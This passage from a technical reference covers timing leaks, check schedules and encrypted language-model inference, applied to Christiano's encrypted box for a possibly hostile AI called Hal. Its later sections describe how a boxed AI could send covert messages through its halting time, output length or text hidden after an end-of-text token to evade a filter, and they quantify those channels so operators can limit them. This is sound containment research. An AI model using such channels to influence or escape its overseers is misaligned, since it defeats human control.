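Each design can also leak up to 62 bits through the stopping time, which brings the total for the flexible design with 16 epochs to 94 bits. Rounding the stopping time up to the next second reduces that total to 64 bits. Under homomorphic encryption, only the leakage through the stopping time remains.

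### Sending outputs on a predicted schedule

The idea of dividing a run into epochs came from earlier work on programs that produce many outputs. In *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) place a component called a mitigator between a system and the outside world to hold back each output until a scheduled time. The system's designers can choose any limit on leakage, but a stricter limit makes the system slower.

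Suppose the mitigator starts by predicting one output per second. An output ready after 0.4 seconds leaves at second 1, and one ready after 1.7 seconds leaves at second 2. If no output is ready at second 3, the prediction has failed and anyone watching can see the gap. The mitigator then doubles the interval, so the next outputs leave at seconds 5, 7 and 9, until another prediction fails.

An observer who knows the rule can predict every departure between two failures, so only the positions of the failures carry information. Myers, Zhang and Askarov, in *New methods for controlling timing channels*, derive the limit as follows.

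1. An epoch is the period between two failed predictions. If the system produces at most M outputs, an epoch can contain any number of them from 0 to M, so it can turn out in M + 1 ways.
2. N epochs can turn out in at most (M + 1)ᴺ ways, which gives a leakage of at most N × log₂(M + 1) bits.
3. Each failure doubles the interval, so N grows only with the logarithm of the total time T. M can't grow faster than T itself. The leakage is therefore at most proportional to (log T)².

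In the example, the mitigator can fail at most 24 times in a year, which makes 25 epochs. The system can produce at most 31.5 million outputs, so each epoch contributes at most 24.9 bits and the limit for the year is about 620 bits. Without the mitigator, a program that chose each second whether to send something or stay silent could leak 31.5 million bits. Random delays would slow the leak, but the total would still grow in proportion to time.

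A hostile program that uses the failures as signals also slows its own output. After 24 failures, its outputs leave more than six months apart. Myers and colleagues let the mitigator return to a faster schedule if enough of its allowance for failures remains, so that honest programs can recover from a bad start.

The limit holds only if the mitigator calculates its schedule from public information and what it has already revealed. If it used the secret data to predict the next output, the schedule would leak that data. The mitigator also has to release outputs exactly on time. The limit covers only the timing of outputs, so their contents need separate protection.

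In 2011, Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, extended the method to servers that answer requests. The mitigator may then use the time and type of each request, which are public. Their limit is

log₂(M + 1) × ((R − 1) × (l + 1) + log₂(T_w + 1) + 1)

Here M is the number of requests and R is the number of request types. A type can cause l failures before the mitigator also starts slowing it down for other types' failures. T_w is the longest time a request can take, which Zhang and colleagues set to 300 seconds because the Firefox browser timed out after that long.

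Myers and colleagues tested this on a web page that sends 49 requests to load. Sorting the requests into seven types increased the loading time by about 30 per cent and limited the leakage to 850 bits per 100,000 requests, less than a hundredth of a bit per request. With only two types, the leakage limit was lower, but the page took almost three times as long to load. For a webmail server, they report a limit of 450 bits for a full year with one request per second.

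Suppose an encrypted program returns a single answer. If the mitigator first schedules the answer for step 1 and doubles the total time after each failure, it releases the answer at the first power of two after the program halts, which is the doubling schedule from the previous section. The general limit greatly overstates the leakage of this schedule because it allows for further timing variation after the only answer has been released. Counting the possible release times directly gives a much lower figure.

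### Four check schedules for a budget of 2⁴⁰ steps

Suppose the key holder allows a hidden program 2⁴⁰ steps, about 1.1 trillion. The evaluator continues from a saved state after each check, and the key holder tells it to stop once the done-flag is 1. The last two columns show how many steps the evaluator runs for a short program and a longer one.

| When the key holder checks | Possible outcomes | Maximum leakage | Program needs 1,000 steps | Program needs 3 billion steps |
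|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 2⁴⁰ | 40 bits | 1,000 | 3 billion |
| Every 2³⁰ steps | 1,024 | 10 bits | 1.07 billion | 3.22 billion |
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, …, 2⁴⁰ | 42 | 5.4 bits | 1,024 | 4.29 billion |
| Only at the end | 1 | 0 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |

The doubling schedule has 41 checks but 42 possible outcomes, because a program may still be unfinished at the last check. Schedules with more frequent checks also have this extra outcome, but it adds almost nothing to their leakage. The 0 in the last row is correct only if the key holder keeps the final flag private. Announcing whether the program finished would reveal one bit.

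Equal intervals are a poor choice for short programs. The program that needs 1,000 steps runs for over a billion, and its stopping time can still reveal almost twice as many bits as under doubling. Equal intervals waste fewer steps on long runs. A program that needs 600 billion steps stops after 600.2 billion under equal intervals but after 1.1 trillion under doubling. A key holder who doesn't mind wasting up to a billion steps on a short program can start doubling at 2³⁰, which leaves 12 outcomes, or 3.6 bits.

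Spreading the checks further apart reduces the leakage surprisingly little. If each check comes at four times the step count of the last, there are 22 outcomes and the maximum leakage falls by less than one bit per run, to 4.5 bits. With this spacing, the evaluator may carry out almost four times as many steps as the program needs.

An ordinary processor completes 2⁴⁰ steps in about 18 minutes, but the fastest version of *Virtual Secure Platform* would take more than 27,000 years. A budget of 2²⁰ cycles would take that machine about ten days. With this budget, checking at every cycle could reveal 20 bits instead of 40. Doubling could still reveal 4.5 bits, so the smaller budget does little to reduce its leakage.

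### Adding up the runs

Two runs with 42 outcomes each can end in 42 × 42 = 1,764 ways. The logarithm turns this multiplication into addition, so the limit for two runs is 5.4 + 5.4 = 10.8 bits. A program that runs once a day for a year can send nearly 2,000 bits, enough for about 245 characters of text. If the data include a 128-bit encryption key, the program could send the whole key in 24 days.

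To send more information each day, the program needs input that indicates what it has already sent. The date or a counter saved from the previous run would be enough. If an honest evaluator repeats exactly the same encrypted run, the program halts at the same step and reveals nothing new.

Repeating a run is more dangerous on Ascend, because the server could run a different program on the same data, or change the list of epochs, and collect up to L bits each time. Fletcher and colleagues considered binding the program, data and settings so that the server could only repeat the original run. They found that this fails because traffic from other devices can delay the chip's memory accesses, which may lead the chip to choose different rates. Instead, they have the chip erase its key when the user ends the session, so that nobody can run a program on the encrypted data again.

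Under homomorphic encryption, memory delays slow the evaluator but don't change how many steps the hidden program needs. The key holder can stop a dishonest evaluator from collecting more bits with altered inputs by decrypting the flags for only one run per input, provided there is a way to check that the flags are genuine.

Bits from different signals within one run add in the same way. In Christiano's box, a done-flag checked at doubling intervals would raise the limit from the friendliness test's single bit to about 6.4 bits.

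The number of runs affects how many bits are revealed far more than their length does. Suppose the operator combines a week's jobs into one run with one done-flag. The budget is seven times as large, but doubling still gives only 45 outcomes, or 5.5 bits. Over a year this comes to fewer than 300 bits instead of nearly 2,000, but the operator has to wait for the whole batch before getting any answer.

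The key holder can calculate all these limits before the first run, because they depend only on the schedule. With a total allowance of 100 bits, for example, the key holder could permit 18 runs with doubling and use a fixed budget after that.

### Worst-case and average leakage

Counting outcomes treats a rare stopping time the same as a common one. Under Shannon's measure, the usual alternative, an outcome with probability p reveals log₂(1/p) bits, and the average leakage is the mean of these values, weighted by probability.

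If all 99 starting numbers in the Collatz example are equally likely and the only check comes after step 35, a finished run reveals 0.25 bits, because 83 of the numbers finish by then. An unfinished run reveals 2.6 bits, because it leaves 16 possibilities. On average, the check reveals 0.64 bits, while counting the two outcomes gives 1 bit.

The unfinished run reveals more than the supposed maximum of one bit because that maximum applies to what an observer is certain to learn. Fletcher and colleagues illustrate this with a program that produces one trace if three secret bits are 001 and another trace otherwise. An observer then has a one in eight chance of learning all three bits at once, even though there are only two traces.

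Even with such tricks, an observer's chance of guessing the whole secret correctly rises by at most a factor of N, where N is the number of possible outcomes. Under the doubling schedule, an observer with a one in a million chance of guessing a password would have at most a 42 in a million chance after one run.

The average leakage can be far below the figure obtained by counting outcomes. Suppose an honest program finishes between the same two checks in 90 per cent of its runs, and the other 41 outcomes share the remaining 10 per cent equally. The average leakage is then about 1 bit per run instead of 5.4. The average is more informative for a hospital that runs a trusted program and knows roughly what its inputs look like.

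For a hostile program such as Hal, the key holder should use the count, since the program can raise the average to the full 5.4 bits by using all 42 outcomes equally often. Measuring its past behaviour doesn't help, because a program that has halted between the same two checks every day for a year can start using the other 41 outcomes the next day.

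## Timeouts and random delays in private database queries

A limit of a few bits per run is too loose when one bit can reveal that a particular person has a particular disease. Owners of private databases face this problem when they run queries written by outsiders. Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan (2011) showed in *Differential Privacy Under Fire* that a query can be written to reveal a fact through its running time, and they built a system to prevent this. The program is the adversary, as in Christiano's box, but its author is waiting outside for the signal, as on Ascend.

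### A query that pauses at one record

These databases use a standard called differential privacy. A randomised program is differentially private if changing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result. Formally, for any two databases that differ in one record and any set S of results,

P(result from the first is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from the second is in S)

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

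With ε = 0.1, one record can make a result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. For a query that counts patients over 40, the owner can meet this limit by adding random noise to the count. The owner sets a total allowance for ε, deducts a share for each query, and stops answering when the allowance runs out.

PINQ and Airavat, two systems of the time, accepted outsiders' queries on these terms. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a query that returns 0 for each record but pauses if the record contains the fact the outsider wants to learn. The answer is always 0 plus noise, so it reveals nothing, but the outsider can learn the fact from the delay. Airavat's designers knew about this leak and argued that it was very slow. Haeberlen and colleagues reply that learning even one bit with certainty breaks differential privacy. By that standard, checking a done-flag at doubling intervals would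 also be unacceptable.

Cutting off slow queries doesn't solve the problem, because a query can also signal by being fast. It can spend two milliseconds on every record except the target, which it finishes immediately. It can also fill the memory, so that cleanup slows the computer later. Cancelling the whole query also leaks information, because the outsider sees the cancellation. Airavat had the same weakness, since it rejected any query that tried to write to shared memory and a query could signal by triggering a rejection.

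### A fixed time for every record

The system that Haeberlen and colleagues built, called Fuzz, breaks each query into microqueries that see only one record each.

1. The query's author supplies a time limit T and a default value.
2. Fuzz runs the microquery on the first record. If it finishes early, Fuzz waits until T before moving on.
3. If the microquery is still running shortly before T, Fuzz stops it, clears its memory and uses the default value as its result.
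4. Fuzz does the same for every other record, combines the results and adds noise.

The total time depends on the number of records and on T, but not on what the records contain. Fuzz treats the number of records as public.

Making a microquery overrun to produce the default value gives the outsider nothing new, because the default has to be a value that the microquery could have returned anyway, and the noise is already large enough to hide any single record's contribution. This holds only if the time limit applies to each record separately. If Fuzz replaced the answer to the whole query with a default, one person's record could change the entire answer.

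Honest users can choose T by testing their query on invented data and adding about 10 per cent to the longest running time they see. If T is too short, the answer becomes less accurate but no less private.

To stop a hostile microquery on time, Fuzz runs a timer on a second processor core and reserves 10 microseconds per record for stopping and cleaning up. It keeps each microquery's data in a separate area of memory that it can discard with a single instruction. When a query splits the database into parts, Fuzz adds dummy rows to each part until it is as large as the original database.

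Haeberlen and colleagues timed three honest queries on 10,000 synthetic records. One counted visits to a website by network, one compared men's and women's incomes in census data, and one sorted points into three clusters. The census query took 2.5 times as long as on an unprotected system, and the clustering query took 6.8 times as long, or 12.7 seconds. Fuzz spent most of this time waiting. Clustering was the slowest because Fuzz padded each of the three clusters to 10,000 rows, although they contained only 10,000 rows in total.

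They also wrote five hostile queries and ran each one with and without the target in the database. On the unprotected system, four of them took between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds longer when the target was there. The fifth, which signalled by finishing early, produced a difference of 6 milliseconds. To produce a one-second difference, it would have had to spend a second on each of the other records, which would have taken nearly three hours. With Fuzz, the difference was less than a microsecond for all five.

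Other researchers later broke Fuzz's protection using arithmetic on extremely small numbers, which can take a processor longer than ordinary arithmetic. Encrypted programs don't have this weakness, because the evaluator computes the same gates whatever the values are.

Fuzz's method would also work for encrypted programs. Each microquery would get its own step budget and return the default value if it didn't finish. The overhead is moderate because each microquery does a small task, so its longest running time is easy to estimate. An AI's work on one long problem usually can't be split up this way, so the operator would have to set a single limit for the whole run.

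### Random padding between hospitals

Worst-case padding can multiply when one operation's output is the next one's input. Bater, He and colleagues (2018), in *Shrinkwrap*, studied how hospitals could query their combined records without showing them to each other. The hospitals use secure multi-party computation, as in Terrisse's demonstration. The size of each intermediate table and the time needed to compute it would still reveal something about the records, so earlier systems padded every table with dummy rows up to its maximum size.

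Suppose a query selects patients with a certain diagnosis, matches them with prescriptions, and matches the result with a third table. If every table has n rows, the three padded results have n, n² and n³ rows. If each operation keeps one row in a thousand, the final padded result has a billion times as many rows as the real one.

Shrinkwrap adds a random number of dummy rows instead. It draws the number from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on both sides. The peak is far enough above zero that negative draws are rare. Shrinkwrap treats a negative draw as zero because it can't remove real rows. This weakens the guarantee slightly by adding a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality above.

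The amount of padding depends on how many rows one person's record can add to a table. Bater and colleagues used a privacy budget of ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00005. If a single table gets the whole budget, their formula gives an average of about 19 dummy rows when a record can add one row, and about 1,940 when it can add 100.

Shrinkwrap was tested on a year of records from two Chicago hospitals, with two secure computation protocols. The table shows how much faster it was than full padding.

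| Matching operations in the query | Speed-up with the slower protocol | Speed-up with the faster protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 5 times | smaller |
| 2 | about 10 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 33 times | 35 times |

A query with no matching operations gained less because its tables didn't multiply in size. Dividing ε equally among the operations sometimes backfired. In one query, an operation received so little of ε that its random padding was no smaller than full padding, and calculating the random amount made the operation slower.

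Shrinkwrap relies on calculating, from the structure of the query, how much one record can change the size of each table. It also assumes that all parties follow the protocol, so these tests don't show how random padding would perform against a hostile program.

### When a random delay is enough

Haeberlen and colleagues also considered adding a random delay to the running time, but built the fixed-time version. In *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*, Ratliff and Vadhan (2024) worked out when a random delay is enough.

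The program must be timing-stable, meaning that adding or removing one record changes its running time by at most a known number of steps, t. This must hold even when the observer knows the program's answer. Ratliff and Vadhan give the example of a program that reads a secret bit and returns a random one, taking 6 instructions if the two bits are equal and 7 if they differ. The answer and the running time are each random on their own, but anyone who sees both can work out the secret bit.

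A timing-stable program can be protected by a delay drawn from a Laplace distribution with its peak at μ steps. Its width is proportional to t/ε, and negative draws again count as zero. The guarantee then holds with

δ = 2 × e^(−ε(μ − t)/t)

One of their examples sums the records and adds noise to the total. If every record is 0 or 1, t is 8 instructions, with three for reading one more record and five for drawing the noise, since larger noise takes longer to draw. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) had shown that an observer can use this timing difference to predict the size of the noise, which undoes the protection the noise gives.

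With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives an average delay of about 125 instructions. Choosing the delay at random takes about 900 more. Both are negligible for a sum over a million records, which takes 3 million instructions. If every run were padded to the time needed for the largest database a 32-bit computer could address, each would take about 13 billion instructions.

Ratliff and Vadhan assume that every instruction takes the same time. This isn't true of ordinary processors, but it is closer to true of encrypted ones.

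Many programs are not timing-stable, however. If each record can add at most t steps, the running time can grow at most linearly with the number of records, which rules out sorting lists of unlimited length, for example. A random delay also seems to give only the weaker guarantee with δ, because it can make a run longer but never shorter.

*Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (Ratliff and Vadhan, 2025) studies how to achieve the full guarantee, with δ = 0. If the maximum size of the database is public, padding to the worst case is enough. If it isn't, their program first estimates the size by checking whether the database is larger than some threshold, and doubles the threshold after every "yes". It randomises the answers so that the estimate is differentially private. It then discards any records beyond the estimate and runs a padded program on the rest. Occasionally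 the estimate is far too low and the result is useless. Ratliff and Vadhan prove that some risk of this kind is unavoidable, because the program must sometimes behave on a huge database exactly as it does on an empty one.

### Random delay for a program that chooses when to stop

Differential privacy hides what any one record contributes, but Hal's message need not depend on any one record. A random delay would have to hide the difference between any two stopping times Hal could choose, so t would be as large as the whole step budget. For a budget of a million steps, with the same ε and δ as before, the formula gives an average delay of 15.5 million steps. Always running for the full million steps would take far less time and reveal nothing.

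A shorter delay blurs the signal, but Hal can compensate by choosing stopping times further apart. None of these papers includes a calculation of how much a program could send this way, so the one below is this reference's own.

Suppose the budget is a million steps, and the evaluator stops between 0 and 999 steps after the program halts, with every delay equally likely. An observer usually can't tell whether a program halted at step 5,000 or step 5,100. But if Hal halts only at multiples of 1,000 steps, the possible end times don't overlap. A run that halts at step 5,000 ends by step 5,999, and one that halts at step 6,000 ends at step 6,000 or later. The observer can therefore identify all 1,000 stopping times without error, so Hal can send about 10 bits, compared with 19.9 bits without the delay.

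No other choice of stopping times would let Hal send noticeably more. The run can end at any of 1,000,999 steps, and the delay spreads each stopping time evenly over 1,000 of them. Hal can therefore send at most log₂(1,000,999 / 1,000) bits, which is also about 10.

| Random delay | Average delay | Most that Hal can send per run |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 steps | 19.9 bits |
| 0 to 999 steps | 500 steps | 10.0 bits |
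| 0 to 99,999 steps | 50,000 steps | 3.5 bits |
| 0 to 999,999 steps | 500,000 steps | 1.0 bit |
| 0 to 9,999,999 steps | 5 million steps | 0.1 bits |

A random delay of up to the whole step budget still leaks one bit, because Hal can either halt at once or use every step. If the delay can be up to ten times the budget, the observer can tell these two choices apart in about one run in ten, which averages 0.1 bits per run over many runs.

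A random delay has no advantage here over rounding up the number of steps. If the evaluator continues to the next multiple of 1,000 steps, the stopping point is also consistent with 1,000 possible running times, and the average delay is also about 500 steps. Rounding is simpler and doesn't depend on keeping a random number secret.

Under homomorphic encryption, the key holder could add a random delay by sending an encrypted random number along with the program. After the program halted, the interpreter would count down from that number before setting the done-flag. The interpreter would have to prevent the program from accessing the number. Otherwise, if the delay were 300 steps, the program could halt 300 steps earlier to cancel it.

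## Encrypted language models and text of unknown length

A random delay is a poor defence against a program that controls when it stops, so the operator of a box still needs a step budget or a check schedule. Both are easier to set for a language model than for most programs.

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, picks one (often the highest-scoring one) and adds it to the context, which is the prompt plus the text generated so far. Generation ends when the model picks a special end-of-text token.

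In a standard dense model, every token passes through the same layers, and each layer multiplies by the same tables of numbers, called weights, so no loop inside a step depends on what the text says. A step takes longer when the context is longer, but the evaluator knows the context length because it equals the length of the prompt plus the number of steps so far. The evaluator mainly doesn't know how many tokens the answer needs. The end-of-text token therefore serves as the done-flag, and the step budget is a number of tokens.

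Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, tested whether the amount of computation in a step depends on the text. They ran three prompts on a small model and counted the bootstraps, which take up most of the running time. The counts were identical at all eight steps. The running times differed by less than 2 per cent, no more than repeated runs of the same prompt did.

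### Features that make the work depend on the text

Many models save computation by doing less work on easy text. These savings mostly disappear under encryption.

A model with early exit skips its remaining layers once its confidence score for the next token is high enough. The evaluator can't read the encrypted score, so it has to run every layer.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. If a model has 128 experts and uses 8 per token, the evaluator can't see which 8, so it has to compute all 128, which is 16 times as much work in that part of the model. Fletcher and colleagues had the same problem with programs made of many basic blocks. Kanpak and Unat expect their method to carry over to mixture-of-experts models with a different formula for the work required, but they measured only dense models.

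Speculative decoding uses a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. With a four-token draft, each pass adds between one and five tokens, depending on how many the large model accepts. The evaluator can't see this number, so it needs 1,000 passes to guarantee 1,000 tokens, as many as without drafts. Letting the evaluator see the number would reveal how predictable the text is. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes attacks on ordinary chatbots that infer this from response times.

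Tool calls are harder to handle. A model might stop mid-answer to request a web search, and an ordinary search engine can't act on an encrypted request. Somebody has to decrypt it, which also reveals the request's timing. A simple tool such as a calculator could run under encryption, but the evaluator would have to run it at every point where the model might call it.

### Decrypting each token or generating a fixed number

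There are two ways to generate text with an encrypted model. In the interactive design, the key holder picks every token.

1. The key holder encrypts the prompt and sends it to the evaluator.
2. The evaluator runs the model once and returns the encrypted scores.
3. The key holder decrypts the scores and picks a token. It then encrypts the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, and sends it back.
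4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the key holder picks the end-of-text token and stops replying.

This design needs no padding, but the evaluator can learn the exact length of the answer by counting the rounds. Designers of encrypted language models often accept this leak. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim et al., 2025) does not protect the number of generated tokens, and *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen et al., 2026) treats the sequence length and the running time as public.

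The length and timing of an answer can reveal a lot about its content. Ordinary chatbots send their answers piece by piece over an encrypted connection, so an eavesdropper can see the size and timing of each packet. *Whisper Leak* (2025) trained classifiers on these patterns to detect whether a conversation was about a particular sensitive topic. For most of the 28 models tested, the classifiers scored above 98 per cent on a measure that rewards finding the target conversations and penalises false alarms. *NetEcho* (2025) explains how an eavesdropper can also estimate the number of tokens in a packet and their length in characters. The interactive design reveals less, mainly the number of tokens, because its ciphertexts can all have the same size and its steps take a predictable time.

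In the offline design, the evaluator picks the tokens without being able to read them. Kanpak and Unat built the first system that runs this whole loop on graphics cards.

1. The key holder sends the encrypted prompt and a fixed number of tokens to generate, and can then go offline.
2. The evaluator runs the model and obtains encrypted scores.
3. It turns the scores into an encrypted list that has a 1 for the highest-scoring token and a 0 for every other token.
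4. It multiplies this list by the table of embeddings. The zeros remove every row except that of the chosen token, and the evaluator adds the result to the encrypted context.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has generated the requested number of tokens, and then returns all the lists.
6. The key holder decrypts the lists and cuts the text at the first end-of-text token.

For step 3, Kanpak and Unat use a method from *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (Avitan, Baruch and colleagues, 2025) that repeatedly widens the gap between the highest score and the rest. Avitan and colleagues report that their methods are 24 to 35 times faster than earlier ones. The list is only approximate, so if one token gets 0.9 and another 0.1, the model continues from a blend of the two. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language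 Models* (2025) proposes reordering the vocabulary to make generation more stable, and tests this without encryption.

Kanpak and Unat calculate that the interactive design would save only 2.2 per cent of the evaluator's time per token on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI. It would also keep the key holder online for 4.72 hours to receive 16 tokens. But this comparison assumes that both designs generate the same number of tokens. If the answer ended after 2 of the 16, the interactive design could stop there and save most of the computation. The offline design's extra computation therefore comes mainly from padding after the answer ends, since picking the tokens under encryption adds very little work.

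### Decrypting only the done-flag

The offline design can also use a check schedule, with a done-flag that the evaluator builds from the end-of-text token's entry in each list.

These systems use CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic. A decrypted CKKS value contains a small error that depends on the secret key, and an attacker who sees decrypted values can use these errors to recover the key. Kanpak and Unat's security proof therefore assumes that the key holder never visibly acts on a decrypted value, which rules out asking for more tokens because the flag was 0. They note that rounding the value first isn't enough to restore the guarantee. The known remedy is to add enough random noise to hide the error, but this requires a proven limit on the error's size, which they did not establish.

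The interactive design has the same problem at every token. With CKKS, the number of possible stopping points correctly measures the leakage only if the key holder also takes this precaution.

### Keeping a boxed AI's text closed

The interactive design is unsuitable for a boxed AI because the key holder decrypts the text while the AI is still writing it. The opening sentences are readable before the rest exists, so no filter can check the whole answer first. Having a program pick the tokens instead of a person would not help much, because the program would still handle the unencrypted text on an ordinary computer, which Christiano designed his box to avoid.

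In the offline design, the text stays encrypted until it is complete. The evaluator can then run a filter on it, as in Christiano's plan. The filter needs input of an agreed length, which the fixed number of tokens provides. If the filter is a language model that processes the text once and outputs yes or no, it needs a single pass of known length. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) proposes a related homomorphic filter against prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.

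The box needs one change to Kanpak and Unat's procedure. Their key holder decrypts everything and then cuts the text, so a boxed AI could write an innocent answer, an end-of-text token and then a hidden message. A filter that stopped reading at that token would miss the message. The evaluator should therefore blank everything after the token before the filter runs. After each token, the evaluator can update the done-flag d as in the Collatz program, using the end-of-text entry e in the current list as the halting signal, and multiply the next list by 1 − d. The model keeps generating text after the end-of-text token, but only blanks reach the output.

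Because CKKS is approximate, the flag d can drift. If e is 0.0001 instead of 0 at every ordinary token, d rises to 0.33 after 4,000 tokens even though the answer hasn't ended. The evaluator can correct this by occasionally replacing d with 3d² − 2d³, which turns 0.01 into 0.0003 and 0.99 into 0.9997. In this example, every 100 tokens would be often enough. Small errors in the lists don't change the released text, because the key holder takes the largest entry in each.

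Unlike Christiano's box, these systems also leave the model's weights unencrypted. Kanpak and Unat prove that the evaluator can't distinguish an encryption of the prompt from an encryption of zeros. Christiano used the same kind of argument, which means that the model can't send a message based on its prompt through the encrypted run. But anyone with access to the computer could copy the weights and run the model without encryption. Encrypting the weights would prevent this but take more computation.

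### How fast encrypted models run

According to *HE-Guardrail*, research on encrypted language models began with the pass over the prompt and later moved to generation. Speeds for the two are not comparable because a pass over the prompt processes many tokens at once, while generation needs a new pass for each token.

Most of the recent results are for Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) speeds up generation by storing intermediate results for earlier tokens in encrypted form, so the evaluator doesn't have to recompute them at each step. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds a second encryption scheme for operations that are slow in CKKS. The table lists the main results, all on Nvidia graphics cards.

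| Source | Model | Hardware | Time | What the time covers | Next token picked under encryption and fed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | eight B200s | 43 seconds | one pass over a 128-token prompt | no |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | one H100 | 366 seconds | one pass over a 128-token prompt | no |
| *Cachemir* | Llama-3-8B | A100 | under 100 seconds | one generated token, estimated from separate parts | no |
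| *ROSETTA* | Llama-3-8B | one A100 | 311 seconds | one generated token with a context of 512, added up from separate parts | no |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | one H100 | 544 seconds | one generated token, measured in full | yes |

The figures for a single pass look reliable. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 370 seconds on one H100 for a prompt of the same length, almost exactly what Fan and colleagues reported.

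The figures for generation are less certain. *ROSETTA*, which shares three authors with *Cachemir*, timed *Cachemir*'s method in its own software at about 490 seconds per token instead of under 100. The slower figure is probably safer for planning.

Only Kanpak and Unat ran the whole loop. The first token arrived after 4,630 seconds (about 1.3 hours) of processing the prompt, and the next ones came at 6.6 per hour. They used random weights, which doesn't affect the speed, but the model produced no meaningful answers, so their tests can't show how much padding real answers would need. For Llama-3-8B, they project at least 1,569 seconds per token, five times *ROSETTA*'s figure. Picking the token under encryption explains little of this difference. In *MOAI* (2026), picking one of Llama-3-8B's 128,256 possible tokens takes 2.5 seconds, while the listed operations for one of the model's 32 layers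 add up to about 24 seconds.

Encryption slows these models much less than it slows programs on an encrypted processor. Jayashankar and colleagues' pass over the prompt takes 0.02 seconds on one B200 without encryption and 241 seconds with it, a slowdown factor of about 12,000. For *Virtual Secure Platform*, the factor was about two billion. A language model consists largely of additions and multiplications, which CKKS can carry out on thousands of numbers at once, and the evaluator doesn't have to simulate a processor to hide the program.

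Approximation errors can change the text. In Kanpak and Unat's longest tests, the encrypted model matched the unencrypted model's tokens in 24 of 24 cases for one prompt and 16 of 16 for another, but only 5 of 8 for a third. Errors are most likely to change a token when the two highest scores are nearly equal. If one of those scores belongs to the end-of-text token, an error could end the answer early or make it run on.

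### A cap of 32,000 tokens

Suppose the key holder sets a cap of 32,000 tokens and the average answer has 4,000. The padding factor is 32,000 / 4,000 = 8, so seven of every eight tokens the evaluator generates are blanks.

The computation increases more than eightfold, because each token takes longer to generate as the context grows. *ROSETTA*'s time per token rises from 5.2 minutes with a context of 512 tokens to 6.8 minutes with about 8,000. If it kept rising at the same rate, a 4,000-token answer to a short prompt would take about 15 days and the full 32,000 tokens about 187 days, or 12 times as long.

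Kanpak and Unat's formula gives a much steeper increase. For Llama-3-8B, every four tokens of context add 256 bootstraps to each later step, on top of a fixed 2,000 or so. In a long answer, the time per token is therefore almost proportional to the context length, and the total time grows with the square of the answer's length. Generating 32,000 tokens would take about 63 times as long as generating 4,000. Nobody has tested the formula at such lengths, but both systems suggest that counting tokens understates how much running time a high cap adds.

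Revealing the exact length would avoid this padding but leak up to 15 bits. With checks only at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 tokens and so on up to the cap, the run can end at six points. This leaks up to 2.6 bits, and for answers longer than 1,000 tokens the evaluator generates less than twice as many tokens as it needs to.

The key holder could also lower the cap, as long as it doesn't depend on the secret prompt. A cap that is too low does less damage here than in most programs, because the beginning of an answer is often useful on its own. However, a model that reasons at length before answering might reach the cap without giving an answer.

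Unlike the Collatz program, a language model can also adjust its output to fit a cap. The key holder can state the cap in the encrypted prompt and ask the model to finish within it, which reveals nothing new to the evaluator. If a model that follows such instructions could keep its answers within 8,000 tokens without changing their average length, the padding factor would fall from 8 to 2.

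## Halting time, requests for more time and output length as messages

A language model that can shorten its answer to fit a cap can also choose a length for some other reason. Similarly, a boxed AI can choose when to halt and, if the operator accepts requests, whether to ask for more time. Suppose Hal, the AI in Christiano's plan, knows every rule the operator follows and chooses its behaviour to influence the operator. Encryption hides everything the operator doesn't decrypt, so the operator's rules determine how much Hal can convey.

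### A program that leaks through its bill

The problem is older than homomorphic encryption. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem and sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. The program can store data where its owner can read it later. It can use a covert channel, which is something not intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on the load of a shared computer. It can also misuse a legitimate channel, which the owner is supposed to see.

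Lampson's example of a legitimate channel is the bill. The owner needs a copy to get paid, and the program can encode data in it. He writes that restricting the form of bills can cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that reducing it to zero takes more far-reaching measures.

In an encrypted box, the encryption closes the storage and covert channels. The legitimate channels remain, including the done-flag, the filter's verdict, any requests and the size of the output. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. The operator of a box has an easier job, because these channels exist only if the operator opens them. The bill can still be one of them if the operator rents computers by the hour and stops the run when Hal halts, because the invoice then shows roughly when Hal halted.

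Lampson's remedy, which he calls masking, is to let the customer determine everything the program puts into such a channel. Customers would even set their own bills, as they do with purchase orders. The vendor publishes its pricing rules, the customer calculates the price, and the vendor can refuse the job. The operating system then makes the program conform to what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing it down or adding spurious disk accesses. If this takes too many computing resources, a customer who can tolerate some leakage can limit the channel's capacity instead. In an encrypted run, a step budget masks the channel and padding enforces the budget, while a check schedule limits the channel's capacity with less computation.

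In Lampson's problem, the receiver is the program's owner, who wants to read the customer's data. Hal's messages go to the operator, who can release an answer, extend the run or start another one. The operator therefore has to consider what Hal could get them to do, as well as how many bits Hal could send.

### Halting time when only one answer is right

Hal controls when the done-flag becomes 1, so every check of the flag reads one of Hal's outputs, and Hal could finish late even if the problem was easy.

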